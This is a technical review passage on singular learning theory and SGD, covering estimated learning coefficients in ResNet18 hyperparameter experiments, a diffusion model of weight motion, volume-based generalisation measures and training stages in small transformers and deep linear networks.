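Lau and colleagues tested how SGD's settings affect the estimated coefficient of ResNet18, an image-recognition network. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and changed one setting at a time. One setting was momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

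| Setting varied | Values | Settings held fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Lau and colleagues ran each configuration with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so one could not have told them apart by training loss. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave similar results. They show the estimates and accuracies only as curves, so the size of the effects is hard to state precisely.

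All three changes raise the temperature in the formula for nβ, since a momentum of μ acts roughly like dividing the learning rate by 1 − μ. A hotter posterior puts less weight on small differences in loss, so it can favour a simpler basin that fits slightly worse. But between basins that fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow like (nβ)^Δλ, so a higher temperature weakens this preference. The tempered posterior therefore explains the result only if SGD chose between solutions while their losses still differed, or if the constants matter more than the exponents. The formula also predicts that doubling both the learning rate and the batch size should change little. The experiments never varied two settings together, so they do not test this.

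The results are correlations between λ̂ and accuracy, and the settings could affect each separately. After 100,000 steps, a run with batches of 16 has gone through the training images 32 times, compared with 2,048 times for a run with batches of 1,024. The small-batch runs may have generalised better partly because they had less opportunity to memorise images.

The learning rate also limits curvature directly. Gradient descent is unstable in any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 400 at the lowest learning rate and 10 at the highest. The estimator used chains of 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, with nβ about 4,600. At these settings, a quadratic direction with curvature 10 contributes the correct 0.50 to λ̂, but one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.12. If high learning rates flattened the shallower directions as well as the steepest ones, the estimate would fall without any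 change in λ.

Lau and colleagues also added an explicit penalty on large weights and found lower estimates with stronger penalties. This comparison has a further problem because the sampler used the loss without the penalty, so the trained weights were not at a minimum of the loss it sampled. Starting the sampler at a loss 0.01 above the minimum can lower λ̂ by about 46, which would produce the reported trend by itself.

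To show that a lower λ improves accuracy, an experiment would have to change λ while keeping the training settings fixed. The ResNet18 experiments do show that settings that do not appear in the ordinary posterior affect which solution SGD finds.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous material

*Almost Bayesian*, by Max Hennick and Stijn De Baerdemacker, replaces the quadratic minimum with a more irregular landscape. In an ordinary random walk, the typical distance from the start grows like the square root of time. Late in training, a network's weights usually move away from their starting point more slowly than this. Fluids spread slowly through porous rock because many paths lead to dead ends. The weights move slowly for a similar reason, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker use the same mathematics to describe them.

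In their model, the local learning coefficient λ acts as the dimension of the space available to the weights. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how much of that space SGD actually reaches: the volume visited by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of diffusion then gives

distance travelled ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

They also derive a diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale used to measure the motion. With a friction constant set to 1, SGD's long-run density in a region where D is roughly constant is proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the average loss over m examples. The likelihood of those examples is exp(−mL), so this density is a tempered posterior with a flat prior and β = 1/(mD). The temperature depends on λ through D, which is how the theory accounts for regions that SGD has difficulty reaching.

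The paper states that D is larger when λ is small, but this is true only if ξ is greater than 1. At ξ = 0.5, the value used in the main test, D rises from 1 at λ = d_s to 4 at λ = 2d_s.

The first tests measured how far weights moved in several trained models. The first three rows below are for small language models, and the others are for image models.

| Model | Estimated λ | d_s | Exponent of time | Distance after ten times as long |
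|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.1 times |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 1.01 times |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 1.002 times |

Power laws fitted the movement closely, with R² of at least 0.98. The theory predicts that d_s is at most λ, and every model satisfied this. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so d_s ≤ λ exactly when the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever λ is. These results confirm that the weights moved more slowly than a random walk, but not that λ controls their speed. The image models hardly moved at all, probably because they were already near convergence and had a low learning rate.

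The second test compares SGD with a posterior more directly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many copies of a small network to separate two interleaved crescents of points. They used SGLD to approximate the posterior, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method's solutions fell in each cluster. SGD put more of its solutions in one cluster than the posterior did. After they used their formula to correct for temperature, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of proportions was only 0.009.

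This agreement is encouraging, but ξ was chosen by comparing how well different values fit the SGD results. Fitting an adjustable constant to a few clusters gives weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The derivation also assumes that D is constant within a region, so it does not determine how SGD divides its solutions between regions with different λ. The theory assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it does not fully cover Adam and other adaptive optimisers, which are used to train most language models.

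### Measuring volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights would behave almost exactly like a given trained network. They measure similarity by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, usually with a limit of 0.01. A trained network has zero divergence from itself, so the method does not require it to be at a minimum of the training loss.

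The method picks random directions from the trained weights and finds, by repeated halving, how far each extends before the divergence reaches the limit. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the Nth power of this distance. For Gaussian initialisation, the method weights each part of the region by its probability density.

Measuring a region along random directions usually gives far too small an estimate of its volume. Suppose a 1,000-dimensional region is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A typical random direction has components along many of the short axes, so it leaves the region about 1.4 from the center. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have radius 10. The typical estimate is therefore too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

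Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. In large networks, they find these directions using the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The method is very unlikely to overestimate by much. For example, the chance of an estimate 100 orders of magnitude too high is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So when two versions of the method disagree about one network, the larger volume is almost certainly the better estimate.

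For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about one in 10 to the power 360 million. This is roughly 39 bits per weight, but an ordinary stored weight takes at most 32. The trained weights may lie far from typical initial values and so take many bits to specify under this prior, or the volume estimate may still be much too small. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

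Their main comparison uses a ConvNeXt image network with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by rewarding poor performance on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller estimated volume. The difference appeared whether they measured behaviour on test images or ordinary training images, and with or without the correction for flat directions. As in the ResNet18 experiments, the values appear only in plots.

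The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning was at first only slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison images also diverged sharply. This timing fits the idea that overfitting requires more precise weights. However, the poisoned network had to learn additional wrong answers, so we would expect it to need more information than the normal network regardless of how SGD chooses between ordinary solutions.

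The results also do not measure the learning coefficient. When Scherlis and Belrose changed the divergence limit, the volume grew roughly as the limit to the power N/2, the exponent for a purely quadratic loss. They suggest that they may not have found a lower exponent because they used divergence instead of training loss, or because they weighted by a Gaussian. The sampling method is another likely cause. Almost every random direction has some component along a steep direction, so the distance at which the divergence reaches the limit grows like the square root of the limit, even if many other directions are free. As measured by this method, the normal and poisoned networks therefore differ in the constant of the volume law, not in its exponent.

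Measuring volumes is not enough to show that SGD favours larger regions; one would also have to count how often training reaches each region and compare the frequencies with the volumes. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, and measuring it would allow a quantitative test of their hypothesis.

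### Stages in small transformers

In work first posted in 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked the estimated coefficient while training a small transformer and used its changes to divide the training into stages. The network first learned which token (a word or part of a word) tends to follow another, then longer common phrases. Later it formed induction heads, components that recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Induction heads are a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from earlier in the same text.

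The stages connect the estimates to separately testable behaviour, but they do not show that a posterior would go through the same changes. In the polygon network, SGD followed some of the posterior's transitions but never made the clearest one. Testing a transformer in the same way would require sampling posteriors for data sets of many sizes, which is much harder than measuring λ̂ at successive checkpoints.

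As of September 2026, Levine describes this research as limited to relatively small networks and its validation as preliminary. Related methods have since identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. The measurements can therefore be made at larger scale, but the structures remain candidates.

These estimates also have a basic problem. The definition of the local coefficient requires a local minimum, and a transformer in the middle of training is probably not at one. Hoogland and colleagues were surprised that the estimates worked. They speculated that the sampler might be measuring the geometry of a different loss, for which the current weights are a critical point.

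### Which patterns in text affect the estimate

Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet develop this idea in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They tabulate the probability of each continuation after each context, and use singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns called modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations, and its singular value measures its strength. If two tokens occur only as a fixed pair, the pair forms a mode whose strength is the square root of its frequency. A pair that makes up one in 10,000 token pairs has strength 0.01, and one in a million has strength 0.001.

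In the Pile, a large collection of English text, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links openings such as "(ii" and "(v" to a closing bracket. Others involve commas, full stops and line breaks.

Chen and Murfet then ask what happens to λ̂ if the weak modes are removed from the data. They compare two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same random noise, one using the original data and the other using the simplified data. Suppose removing the modes changes the gradient by less than A and the loss by less than B everywhere the chains go. With a constant step size, and leaving aside small errors from finite samples, the two estimates differ by less than

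nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

where Q limits the size of the loss gradient and M limits its rate of change. For nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10, M = 15 and A = B = 0.01, the bound is about 0.27.

Increasing nβ allows weaker patterns to affect the estimate. If the removed patterns change the loss by at most 0.001, the second term is 0.02 at nβ = 10 and 145 at nβ = 72,400, the standard setting for a million examples. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as a kind of resolution control. At a low setting, the estimate reflects the geometry that common patterns create, and at a higher one it also reflects rarer patterns.

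This could explain why estimates work during training. If a network has learned only the strong modes, its weights may be near a minimum of the loss on those modes but not near a minimum of the full loss. Chen and Murfet consider this more plausible than assuming a true minimum, but they have not proved it.

The theorem's conditions are also restrictive. It requires γ to exceed nβM, so the pull towards the trained weights must be stronger than the curvature of the loss, scaled by nβ, in every direction. By the quadratic formula for λ̂, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. The proof therefore applies only where the pull makes the estimate substantially too low. With the settings used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), the curvature would have to stay below 30. The paper has no measurement for a large transformer, but cites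 150 for a much smaller ResNet. The proof also needs large batches, whereas researchers use SGLD because it works with small ones.

### The opposing-staircases problem

In a linear network, the link between strong patterns and early learning has an exact form. The singular values of the matrix that relates inputs to outputs give the strengths of its modes. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that for suitable small initial weights and standardised inputs, the modes evolve independently. With two layers, the amount a learned of a mode with strength s follows

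τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. Each mode stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to s. Stronger modes rise earlier, so the loss falls in steps. Between steps, the network stays near a saddle, a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

In the polygon network, estimates of λ rose as the loss fell. Levine asks whether one can prove an equivalent result for deep linear networks, where both the training path and the Bayesian coefficients are known exactly. Part of the problem is finding the right quantity, because the usual definition of λ fails at a saddle. The volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests using the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and taking the exponent with which it shrinks.

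This exponent does not rise in steps as a two-layer network learns. At each saddle, the loss to second order rises in some directions and falls in others, so it equals the saddle's value along a surface with one dimension fewer than the parameter space. The parameters whose loss is within ε of that value form a layer around the surface with thickness mostly proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 however many modes the network has learned. With one weight per layer, the exponent falls from 1 at the saddle at the origin to λ = 1/2 at the final minimum.

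Another option is to treat the network's current matrix as the truth, as Furman and Lau did when they followed a linear network through training. The table compares the two quantities for a two-layer network with all widths equal to 4 and modes of strength 8, 4, 2 and 1. Here τ = 1 and each mode has an initial value of one millionth.

| Modes learned | Loss | Time when the next mode is half learned | Exponent within ε of the current loss | λ with the current matrix as truth |
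|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 0.99 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.90 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.63 | 1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.91 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 8 | 8 |

The last column rises as the loss falls, except at the final step. It also has a Bayesian meaning, since λ/n would be the expected prediction error if the current matrix were the true one. But the true matrix has rank 4 at every step, so these values do not describe the posterior for the actual data. A full solution would need to connect the value at each saddle to that posterior and cover networks with more layers.

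Levine listed the problem as open in September 2026 and suggested running the usual estimator along a simulated training path as a first check. Some of the estimates may be negative, as they were in the polygon network.

A proof would show that the stages of gradient descent and a Bayesian measure of complexity share a geometric basis in at least one family of networks, but not that SGD samples from a posterior. The equation for the modes contains no noise, and the order of learning depends on the initial weights as well as the strengths of the modes. The network can learn weaker modes first if they start with larger values, whereas the posterior does not depend on where training starts.
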